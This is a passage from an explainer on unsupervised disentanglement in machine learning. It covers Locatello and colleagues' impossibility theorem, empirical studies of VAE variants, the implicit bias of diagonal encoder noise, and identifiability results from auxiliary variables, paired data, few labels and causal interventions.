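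When the disc at position 0.9 grows from the 50th to the 90th percentile of size without moving, the first new coordinate rises from 0.82 to 0.97 and the second falls from 0.82 to 0.50. Both coordinates change although only size did. Yet across all discs, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just as position and size are.

Suppose two programs generate pictures. The plain program draws a position and a size from a uniform distribution and paints the disc. The scrambled program draws two numbers from the same distribution, treats them as the new coordinates, converts them back into a position and a size, and paints that disc. Any given picture has the same probability under both programs. Yet a network that outputs position and size is perfectly disentangled with respect to the plain program's variables and completely entangled with respect to the scrambled program's.

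Position and size are a blend of the new coordinates in exactly the same way that the new coordinates are a blend of position and size, because this particular A is its own inverse and applying f twice returns the starting point. If we prefer position and size as the real factors, it is because we know something about discs that is not in the statistics of the pictures.

The construction is simpler for the VAEs of the previous section because their prior is already a standard Gaussian. The conversions in steps 1, 2 and 4 cancel out, so f is a rotation or reflection. Once the codes match the prior, a penalty on total correlation is the same for both versions. Hyvärinen and colleagues find it curious that so many deep generative models assume Gaussian latent variables, since this brings back the rotation problem of linear models in addition to the nonlinear one.

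### Why more data cannot help, and what biases have to do

More pictures give a better estimate of how often each kind of picture occurs. With unlimited data, we would know the distribution P(x) exactly, but nothing more. The plain and scrambled programs produce the same P(x), so we still could not tell which one generated the pictures.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 2 with σ = 4 both give heads about 69% of the time. A million tosses would give a very precise estimate of the ratio, but no estimation method could recover μ from them, because the model gives the same probability of heads for every μ and σ with that ratio.

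Suppose somebody thinks, before looking at any pictures, that the plain program is ten times as likely as the scrambled one. Each picture is equally probable under both programs, so seeing it doesn't change the odds. After a billion pictures the odds are still ten to one, and all of that preference came from outside the data.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts unsupervised disentanglement with nearest-neighbour classification, a supervised method that labels a new example by looking at the most similar labelled ones. With enough data, nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best possible predictions. Without labels, no method has a comparable guarantee of finding the factors. It makes sense to ask how much data is needed only once something else has made the factors identifiable. *Finite-Sample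 Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), which studies that question, therefore introduces the problem through models with an additional observed variable, such as a label.

Finding the true factors requires an inductive bias, and Locatello and colleagues argue that both the model and the data must have one. The model's bias determines which of the equally good solutions a method returns. Suppose a method always returns position and size when trained on disc pictures. That answer is right if the plain program made the pictures and wrong if the scrambled program did, but the method returns it in both cases because the pictures are the same. Whether the answer is correct therefore depends on the process that produced the data. A "bias in the data" means that the processes behind real datasets tend to have the structure that the method favours.

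For example, Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, chose the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear, on the grounds that the nonlinearity behind many natural signals is not strong. Where this is false, their method still gives a definite answer, but there is no reason to expect it to be right.

### How far the theorem reaches

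The theorem is a worst-case result about arbitrary generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues said explicitly that it does not make unsupervised disentangling hopeless in practice. It proves that a scrambled alternative process always exists, but not how often real processes resemble that alternative or how often a trained network would settle on it. There was already some evidence that results in practice could be better than the worst case. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* reports that regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions, was enough to approximately recover the sources of a real mixture whose nonlinearity was of "medium intensity".

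The theorem is about what P(x) determines, so it also doesn't cover the behaviour of any particular architecture or training procedure. A training objective can score one network better than another even when both generate the same P(x), for instance because of how the encoder adds noise. The theorem leaves open whether the β-VAE objective does this and, if so, whether the better-scoring network is the one with the true factors.

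The most important assumption is probably that the functions are unrestricted. The result holds only if the scrambled program is among the candidates, and limiting the functions that may turn factors into data can exclude it. Linear ICA allows only linear functions, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts nonlinear ones. But a vague preference for smooth functions may not be enough. In the worked example, f is almost exactly the linear map A near the middle of the square and becomes steep only towards the edges. For most discs, the scrambled coordinates are therefore close to a sum and difference of position and size, which is not an unusual function for a network to learn.

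The assumption of independent factors probably matters less. Locatello and colleagues noted that their proof needs it, but they expected a similar result for dependent factors. Darmois's construction suggests a possible proof. One could use conditional percentiles to turn the dependent factors into independent ones, rotate those, and convert back. This would again leave the distribution of the factors unchanged, including the dependence between them.

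The requirement that the factors have a density makes more difference than it might seem to. Suppose a disc is large with probability 0.3 and, independently, on the left with probability 0.4. The four kinds of picture then have these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Small | 0.28 | 0.42 |

In a two-by-two table, the row and the column are independent only if the products along the two diagonals are equal. They are equal here, since 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.18 × 0.28. If we rearrange the four kinds so that a different pair shares a diagonal, the products are no longer equal. Independence alone is therefore enough to recover these two factors, apart from their names and order.

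This escape depends on the unequal probabilities. If all four kinds of picture were equally common, every arrangement would pass the test. The standard benchmark, dSprites, is in this position because it contains every combination of its five factors exactly once. One could shuffle the images among the combinations in any order, and the five resulting "factors" would still be perfectly independent. The frequencies of the images therefore contain no information about the true factors. A network that finds them must rely on which images look alike and on a built-in tendency to give similar images similar codes.

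If the functions are unrestricted, unlabelled data do not guarantee even linear decodability, which means that a weighted sum of the new coordinates recovers each factor. When the factors are Gaussian, the theorem's f is only a rotation or reflection, so a weighted sum still recovers each factor, as with the mixed code of position and size. But other changes are also undetectable. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes them more generally through measure-preserving maps, functions that move points without changing their overall distribution. For example, we can take two independent standard Gaussian factors and rotate each point about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. The density is unchanged, so the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. But (1, 0) moves to (0.54, 0.84) and (2, 0) moves to (−0.83, 1.82). Straight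 lines through the origin become spirals, and no weighted sum of the new coordinates recovers the original factors.

### Was this already known?

Much of the 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues was already known. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a "slight variation" on what Darmois had shown in 1952. Locatello and colleagues had already acknowledged that the result might not surprise readers who knew the literature on ICA or causality, and they cited Hyvärinen and Pajunen. The main novelty they claimed was the explicit construction of two sets of variables that are completely entangled with each other. They also pointed out that the result is intuitive for Gaussians but also holds for distributions that a rotation changes, such as uniform ones.

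This reply is fair against Darmois. His construction leaves one variable unchanged (height remains height) and changes only its partner, so the two solutions are not completely entangled. The reply is less convincing against Zhang and Chan, who described nearly the same method eleven years before Locatello and colleagues. They make each independent variable Gaussian, multiply by an orthogonal matrix, and then transform each coordinate however they like. The outputs are independent, and with a suitable matrix every output depends on every input. Locatello and colleagues added the requirement that the matrix have no zeros, a step that restores the original distribution, and a proof that these two additions together give complete entanglement.

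These are modest additions to the mathematics. The larger contribution was to apply the result to a field that had developed partly to get around it. By Locatello and colleagues' account, the lack of identifiability results for nonlinear ICA had helped to motivate other approaches, including Schmidhuber's factorial codes. Their theorem covers every method that uses only unlabelled data and places no restrictions on the generating process, so changing only the training objective does not avoid the problem.

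## Did the methods work in practice, and why did some runs succeed?

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether the biases of VAEs happen to suit the datasets people use. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same 2019 paper by training the leading methods under the same conditions.

### The 12,000-model study

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (2019) compared new implementations of six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. Each method has one main setting, the strength of its penalty, and the study fixed six values of it in advance. Every combination of method and value was trained on each of seven datasets from 50 random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 networks, which would take a single graphics processor about two and a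 half years to train. The datasets were dSprites and three harder versions of it, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (cars) and SmallNORB (toys). All the networks had the same architecture, the same optimiser and ten code coordinates. The 2020 version of the study added MPI3D, a set of real images of a robotic arm, which brought the total to over 14,000 networks.

No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths, but that would not make the seed matter less.

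The penalties reduced dependence mostly between coordinates of the noisy sampled codes, not of the means that researchers use as the representation. Most of the penalties act only on the sampled codes. Locatello and colleagues estimated the total correlation of both the sampled codes and the means from 10,000 images per network. A stronger penalty in β-VAE and β-TCVAE lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means. DIP-VAE-I kept the means uncorrelated because it penalises their covariance directly.

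For example, suppose the means of two coordinates each have a variance of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8. The encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The covariance stays at 0.16, but each sampled coordinate now has a variance of 1, so the correlation drops to 0.16. If the codes are Gaussian, the total correlation falls from 0.51 nats for the means to 0.01 for the samples, even though the means are as correlated as before.

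Some of the variation also comes from the scores. Locatello and colleagues show a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, whose traversals look about equally good. The FactorVAE has twice the MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the DIP-VAE-I has the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77). Of the two scores, only MIG penalises a code for splitting one factor across coordinates, which DIP-VAE-I tends to do. Most of the scores ranked networks similarly on dSprites and two of its variants but agreed less on the other datasets.

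### Could anyone find the good runs?

Large differences between runs would matter less if people could tell which runs were good. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to do this without labels. They found no penalty strength that worked well in general, and none of the label-free quantities they checked, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, consistently predicted the disentanglement scores.

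They then tried to transfer settings from one dataset to another. They took the method and penalty strength that scored highest on one dataset, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen network. The table shows how often the transferred settings did at least as well.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

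Because ties count as wins, choosing at random would score slightly above 50%. The 2020 version gives similar figures, with 52.7% in the worst case. Only the 80.7% is impressive, but it is of little use in practice because it requires labels for the dataset being analysed. Settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but these are nearly the same dataset.

### Did higher scores make learning easier?

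Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representations, then divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. If a representation makes learning easy, this ratio should be close to 1.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. 3D Shapes was a partial exception. On that dataset, networks with higher MIG or DCI disentanglement tended to need fewer examples when the classifier was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, but not when it was logistic regression. This makes sense, because a decision tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time and so benefits from axis alignment. Logistic regression takes weighted sums, so it can use the mixed code of position and size as easily as the separate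 one.

The ratio is an imperfect measure. Some AnnealedVAE networks had high ratios on the *Scream* version of dSprites because they were about equally inaccurate with 100 examples and with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues also cautioned that few of their networks were well disentangled, so the result might change with better ones. They added that tasks such as fair classification and abstract visual reasoning may depend more on how a code is organised.

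### Why did some codes line up with the factors?

The success of some runs is surprising because a VAE's round prior is the same after any rotation. If nothing else distinguished one rotation from another, a network would put position and size on separate axes only by chance.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the encoder's noise, which is independent in each coordinate and so has a diagonal covariance matrix. They assumed that researchers had chosen a diagonal matrix mainly for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that the choice mattered.

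The disc shows how independent noise can favour one set of axes. Suppose an error in the disc's position changes more pixels than an equal error in its size, so that noise with standard deviations σ₁ in position and σ₂ in size adds a squared reconstruction error of

16σ₁² + σ₂².

Making both kinds of noise tiny would reduce the reconstruction error but increase the KL term. When the noise is already small, the KL term is approximately −ln σ₁ − ln σ₂ plus terms that the noise does not affect. A fixed KL term therefore fixes the product σ₁σ₂, say at 0.01.

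- With separate coordinates, the network can spend its precision where it matters. The best choice is σ₁ = 0.05 and σ₂ = 0.2, which gives an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
- If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, each coordinate is an equal blend of position and size. The error becomes 8.5σ₁² + 8.5σ₂², and the best choice is σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.1, which gives 0.17.

Both codes contain the same information and match the prior equally well. The rotated code is worse only because the network can no longer encode position precisely without also encoding size precisely. In a similar example by Rolínek and colleagues, rotating the code by 45 degrees raises the lowest possible error from 24.5 to 52.4 units.

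Their general argument uses the derivatives of the decoder. For each coordinate j, let cⱼ be the direction and amount by which the image changes when that coordinate changes slightly. The noise then adds an average squared error of

Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ².

If the product of the σⱼ is fixed, the smallest value of this sum depends only on the product of the lengths ‖cⱼ‖. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the vectors cⱼ and the angles between them, but not the volume of the box they span. In two dimensions, a rectangle has the smallest product of side lengths of any parallelogram with the same area. The error is therefore lowest when the vectors cⱼ are perpendicular, meaning that different coordinates change the image in unrelated ways.

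This is close to principal component analysis, which describes data with perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance. But a VAE can use different directions around each image, so its coordinates can follow curves.

The proof simplifies the decoder by treating it as linear near each image, and it changes the noise error slightly to make the mathematics tractable. It also assumes that every coordinate either carries information with little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. Rolínek and colleagues checked that assumption for β-VAE on five datasets and found that the resulting approximation to the KL term was accurate to within 3% for at least 90% of training.

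They also tested the explanation by giving the β-VAE encoder a full covariance matrix, which allowed its noise to stretch in any direction. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score (an adaptation of MIG) dropped from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images without noise or a prior, scored 0.09. This is strong evidence because the diagonal covariance is the important feature according to the theory, and removing it eliminated most of the benefit.

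*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) describes a similar experiment on dSprites, in which disentanglement broadly rose with β when the covariance was diagonal but not when it was full. The paper also gives a simple account of linear VAEs, in which a model with full covariance has infinitely many solutions and requiring the covariance to be diagonal leaves only finitely many.

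### Does this contradict the impossibility theorem?

The theorem is only about the distribution of images, but a VAE's training objective also depends on how well the encoder can describe which codes could have produced a given image. An encoder limited to independent noise in each dimension of the code may be able to do this for one generating process but not for another that produces the same distribution of images.

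Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out when this happens. Rotating independent noise generally makes it dependent. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the noise stays independent under every rotation only if it is Gaussian with the same variance in each coordinate. If the variances all differ, the only harmless changes left are reorderings and sign flips. The scrambled code from the proof of the impossibility theorem would then get a worse training score, even though it generates the same images. (Kumar and Poole also extended the theorem to correlated factors, as Locatello and colleagues had expected would be possible.)

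The condition on the variances matters for the disc. If errors in position and size changed the image by the same amount, the best σ₁ and σ₂ would be equal, and rotating the code would not increase the loss. The noise can separate factors only if they affect the image to different degrees.

If the objective favours one set of axes, the large differences between seeds need explaining. Kumar and Poole suggested that some runs had stopped at worse solutions, to which their result does not apply. They also mentioned that the datasets were finite and that the scores might be sensitive to harmless changes of scale. In their experiment with two-dimensional data, the learned axes settled at a single angle as the training score improved. This supports the first explanation, but they did not test it on the images Locatello and colleagues used.

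Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proved that the β-VAE objective is unchanged by any rotation of the codes. Their theorem allows the encoder's noise to have any covariance, so it does not contradict the previous result. They accepted that diagonal covariance can favour certain axes and that increasing β can strengthen this tendency, but they thought β mostly controls how much the codes of different images overlap. In their tests on dSprites, raising β did not improve the FactorVAE score, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results.

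A prior that is not round, such as a Gaussian with a different variance for each coordinate, did help. Mathieu and colleagues also argued that VAEs can do better than the impossibility theorem implies. Like Burgess and colleagues, they held that the noise favours smooth codes over more convoluted ones. But they pointed out that a coordinate favoured in this way need not be a true factor.

### Small changes to the images could undo it

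The noise pushes a VAE towards certain axes, but these axes are useful only if they match the factors. They often do on the standard datasets, because the datasets' creators chose properties such as position, size and colour, which tend to change the pixels in different ways and by different amounts.

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argued that VAEs had succeeded mainly because of this match. They tested this by altering the images to remove the match while keeping the factors the same.

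1. They trained β-VAE several times on a dataset and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled networks.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern made the image easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one.
3. They applied the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new networks on it.

As a control, they added random noise with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds on 3D Shapes.

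| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On the altered images, β-VAE did barely better than a plain autoencoder did on the original ones (0.06). Random noise did no harm, so the drop must come from the structure of the patterns. Stronger penalties helped somewhat, but mainly after the networks had begun to discard coordinates they needed.

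The last two methods in the table also learn from the order of images in a sequence. SlowVAE is a VAE that assumes few factors change at once, an assumption proven to identify the factors. It still lost most of its score, which suggests that its earlier success came more from the same accidental match than from that assumption. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is not a VAE and was unaffected.

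The results on dSprites are less clear. The patterns reduced β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored lower with random noise (0.16) than with the patterns (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues suggested that the noise hides factors that change few pixels, such as rotation.

The experiment shows that a VAE can lose the factors because of faint details that have nothing to do with them. It doesn't show that VAEs fail on ordinary photographs, since the patterns were designed specifically to mislead VAEs. The researchers wrote that it was an open question whether real data have the convenient structure of the standard datasets. *Disentangling Granularity* adds another reason to be cautious about results on simple images, since its experiments suggest that ordinary VAEs of this family tend to separate only features of low complexity.

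### Choosing runs by agreement

The theory of Rolínek and colleagues also suggested a way to find good runs without labels. If the noise steers successful runs towards the same axes, their codes should match except for order and sign. The codes of unsuccessful runs need not match, because the same factors can be mixed in many ways. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a score called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR).

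Computing UDR involves training networks from many seeds and comparing them in pairs. Each comparison measures how strongly every coordinate of one network is related to every coordinate of the other. A pair scores high if each informative coordinate is strongly related to one coordinate of the other network and unrelated to the rest. A network's UDR is the median score across its comparisons.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 networks, many of them from the study by Locatello and colleagues. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that require labels, or 0.60 when the rankings compared networks across different settings. The four scores' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. Even five comparisons per network were enough for a reasonable ranking. UDR also predicted the fairness of classifiers trained on the representations,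 with a rank correlation of 0.8.

UDR also has the advantage that nobody has to decide what the true factors are. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A network gets a high label-based score only if it learns the description used in the labels, but it can get a high UDR score with whichever description the networks consistently learn.

UDR cannot be used to identify a single good run among bad ones, because no other run matches it. It also doesn't penalise a network for missing a factor, and networks that find fewer factors often score higher. The more basic problem is that different runs can produce the same wrong answer. If VAEs consistently learned the same entangled code from the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues, that code would get a high UDR score. Duan and colleagues partly anticipated this by limiting their assumption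 to non-adversarial datasets, but it is hard to know without labels whether a dataset qualifies.

Locatello and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring but still called unsupervised model selection an open challenge. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose settings for a method that looks for concepts inside language models. UDR typically correlated with how well the method recovered the true concepts, but the paper still described unsupervised model selection as "notoriously difficult".

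More recent work suggests that aligning the axes with the factors may not require a VAE. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) used plain autoencoders, which have no noise to make some axes preferable to others. Across four datasets, their average modularity was only 0.39, against 0.59 for β-VAE, but their explicitness was nearly as high (0.76 against 0.81). The factors were therefore mostly recoverable from the codes but mixed across coordinates. Applying ICA to the codes, with almost no tuning, beat every specialised disentanglement model on average. The datasets were chosen to fit the paper's theoretical assumptions, so the result may not hold for data that violate them.

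## Which assumptions or extra information make the factors recoverable?

The impossibility theorem assumes that we see only unlabelled pictures and that almost any function may have turned the factors into pictures. Every positive result drops one of these assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general pattern. A model specifies which distributions the factors may have and which mixing functions may turn them into data. A scrambling of the factors is undetectable only if it is compatible with both. Linear ICA, for example, succeeds because it combines a linear mixing function with independent non-Gaussian sources.

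### A variable that changes the statistics

Suppose a camera films discs in three sessions. In each session, position and size follow independent bell curves centred on zero, with variances (1, 1) in session 1, (4, 1) in session 2 and (1, 4) in session 3. The data from session 1 form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so that session alone can't reveal whether the factors have been rotated. In session 2, however, rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives coordinates with a correlation of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Requiring independence in all three sessions therefore rules out the rotated coordinates but not the true factors.

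Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that such changes can exclude nonlinear scramblings too. Their argument compares how common the same picture x is in different sessions. Converting a density over factors into a density over pictures requires a correction for how the mixing function stretches space. This correction is the same in every session, so it cancels in a ratio:

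log (p₂(x)/p₁(x)) = ⅜z₁² − log 2.

Estimating how much more common a picture is in session 2 than in session 1 is therefore enough to compute the square of the disc's position, without knowing how the pictures were generated. Comparing session 3 with session 1 in the same way gives the square of the disc's size.

Time-contrastive learning estimates these ratios with an ordinary classifier.

1. Cut a time series into segments and label each data point with the number of its segment.
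2. Train a network to guess the segment from the data point.
3. Remove the final layer, which is linear, and apply linear ICA to the outputs of the layer before it.

A perfect classifier has to encode the log ratios between the segments' probability densities. Each log ratio is a weighted sum of the same functions of the sources (here, their squares), so the last hidden layer contains a linear mixture of these functions, which linear ICA then separates.

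The sources must vary in sufficiently unrelated ways. For n sources with one changing parameter each, the theorem requires at least n + 1 segments. If the variances in our three sessions were (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), every ratio would depend only on z₁² + z₂², and we still couldn't detect a rotation. Squaring also loses the sign of each source. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the signs are recoverable for sources like these, but warned that their procedure might be very difficult to implement.

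In a simulation with 20 sources and a nonlinear mixing network, time-contrastive learning recovered the sources reasonably well, while linear ICA, an older nonlinear ICA method and a denoising autoencoder all failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the method on magnetic recordings of nine volunteers' brains at rest. A classifier using the learned features then identified more accurately than one using the other methods' features whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. The features are therefore useful, but the brain's true sources are unknown, so this result is not evidence that the method found them.

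Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to VAEs. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on an observed variable u, such as a time segment or a class label:

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

The product over i means that the factors are independent once we know u. The functions Tᵢⱼ are the same for every u, while the weights λᵢⱼ(u) change. Qᵢ is a baseline, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both depend on u, the functions are z and z², so k = 2.

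The main theorem needs nk + 1 values of u (five for two such Gaussian factors) whose weights differ in sufficiently unrelated ways. Different factor values must also give different noise-free observations. Any model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the functions Tᵢⱼ up to an invertible linear transformation. Under mild further conditions, it recovers the factors themselves, up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one.

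An important exception is when the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means. The clouds then move but stay round, and rotating all of them together, along with their centres, gives an equally good model. So the factors can be recovered only up to a linear mixture, like our mixed code.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five artificial sources in 40 segments of 1,000 points each. They matched each source to a learned coordinate and averaged the correlations. iVAE's average was above 95%, whereas a plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. Khemakhem's team originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that the sources can be recovered from discrete observations.

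This approach requires someone to find a suitable u. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also calls the prior restrictive because it cannot capture dependencies between factors at a given u. Factors can be correlated overall if u explains the correlation. For example, height and foot length are strongly correlated among children of mixed ages, and using age as u would explain part of that correlation. But tall ten-year-olds also tend to have longer feet than short ten-year-olds, which violates the assumption.

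### Pairs that share some factors

Neighbouring frames of a video usually share most of their factors. Suppose each pair of pictures shows a disc at the same position but in two sizes. In the mixed code, changing the size alters both coordinates, so a model that must represent the difference within each pair by changing only one coordinate cannot use this code.

But such pairs do not exclude every entangled code. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with position if position never changes while the coordinate stays fixed. It is restricted to position if changing the coordinate changes nothing else. They proved that pairs in which only size changes guarantee that the coordinate held fixed within each pair is consistent with position and that the other coordinate is restricted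 to size. But the fixed coordinate need not be restricted to position, so changing it may also change size.

For example, suppose discs are small or large and on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common.

| Disc | Fixed coordinate | Changing coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Small, left | 0 | 0 |
| Large, left | 0 | 1 |
| Small, right | 1 | 1 |
| Large, right | 1 | 0 |

Two discs at the same position always share the fixed coordinate, as the model requires. But changing the code from (0, 0) to (1, 0) turns a small disc on the left into a large one on the right. Pairs in which only position changes would expose the problem, because moving a small disc from left to right changes both coordinates. The same problem can arise when the changing factor is continuous, such as hue, which the code could shift smoothly around the colour wheel by an amount that depends on position.

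Shu and colleagues also considered an easier kind of comparison, in which someone says only which of two objects is larger. This guarantees consistency for size. Comparisons or matched pairs for every factor guarantee full disentanglement, and in their experiments gave consistently high MIG scores on five datasets.

Shu and colleagues also found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other, across 864 networks trained on 3D Shapes to satisfy one property for one factor. They attributed the correlation to the networks' inductive biases, and thought it had misled other researchers into believing that labelling a factor was enough to disentangle it.

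These guarantees depend on knowing which factors a pair shares. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that knowing how many factors changed can be enough. The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible mixing function. It also requires, for each factor, two kinds of pair that both keep that factor unchanged but have no other unchanged factor in common. If the factors are position, size and colour, the two kinds for position could be pairs that keep position and size and pairs that keep position and colour.

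The practical method, Ada-GVAE, also estimates how many factors changed between the two images. It encodes both images and measures the KL divergence between their distributions for each coordinate. Any coordinate whose divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and the largest counts as unchanged. For instance, if the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the midpoint is 2.1 and the first two coordinates count as unchanged. The method averages the two images' distributions for these coordinates, so both images must use the same value, and then trains as a β-VAE.

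Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 networks trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets. Ada-GVAE consistently beat the unsupervised methods, and it usually worked best with β = 1, without a heavier penalty. They could also use the reconstruction error on pairs to pick good runs without labels, which had been the main practical difficulty for unsupervised methods. The networks chosen this way were competitive even with unsupervised networks chosen using full labels.

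Performance was better when fewer factors changed. Extra information could reduce performance if a method was given one changed factor and treated it as the only one when others had changed too. This matters for real video, where the lighting may change just as an object moves. The experiments avoided such unplanned changes because the researchers constructed the pairs from known factors.

### A few labels

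The most direct way to avoid the impossibility theorem is to label the factors for some pictures. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 networks on four datasets to find out how many labels are necessary. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures. 100 pictures are about 0.01% of the dSprites dataset.

One option is to train without labels and use them only to choose the best network. MIG and DCI disentanglement scores computed from 100 labelled pictures gave rankings close to those from 10,000. The other option is to add a term to the VAE's objective that pushes each coordinate towards the labelled value of its factor. With 100 labelled pictures, this option did better than the first in 70.5% of comparisons. Training on both labelled and unlabelled pictures worked better than training on the labelled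 ones alone.

The labels did not have to be precise. Training on them still did better in 64.8% of comparisons when the researchers reduced each factor to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When they labelled only two of the factors, the two options tied. They advised labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors accurately. This takes little effort, but someone has to know what the factors are, and an annotator has to be able to see them. Those requirements rule out many of the cases in which researchers wanted unsupervised learning.

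### Interventions and causal links

The factors discussed so far have mostly been independent, but real factors often affect one another. For example, the height of a lamp affects the length of a shadow. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover both the variables and the causal links between them, often by comparing data from before and after an intervention.

Let z₁ be the lamp's height and z₂ the shadow's length. Their joint density is p(z₁)p(z₂|z₁), with one term for each causal mechanism. If somebody starts choosing lamp heights differently, only p(z₁) changes, say to p̃(z₁). The ratio of the new picture density to the old one is then

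p̃(z₁)/p(z₁).

The correction for the mixing function cancels, as it does in time-contrastive learning, and the ratio depends only on the lamp's height. If somebody tilts the floor instead, p(z₂|z₁) changes and the ratio can depend on both variables, so intervening on an effect may not isolate it the way intervening on a cause can.

The key assumption is sparsity, meaning that each intervention changes only a few mechanisms. If every intervention changed all of them, the ratios would mix all the variables. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this assumption to gene activity, treating each experimental perturbation of a cell as an intervention on a small, unknown set of latent variables. The approach suits biology because laboratories can perform many different perturbations. In other fields, interventions may be impossible,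 for instance when the factor is a person's sex or race.

### Restricting the decoder or the code

The other way to get around the theorem is to restrict the decoders, the functions that turn factors into pictures. Horan and colleagues (2021) assumed local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors changes the picture by an equal distance, whatever the direction. If two decoders with this property generate the same pictures, the map between their factors must also preserve distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection, plus a shift. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA can find the right rotation.

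This strong assumption fails even for our disc, because moving a large disc by one unit changes more pixels than moving a small one.

Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the weaker assumption that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions. The disc meets this condition. Moving it to the right darkens its left edge and brightens its right edge, while enlarging it brightens both, so the two changes have an inner product of zero. The noise in a VAE also favours this arrangement. The guarantee is weaker too. The condition excludes some standard counterexamples, including Darmois's construction, but Gresele and colleagues did not prove that it makes the factors fully identifiable.

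Additive decoders suit pictures of several objects. They generate each object separately and add up the results:

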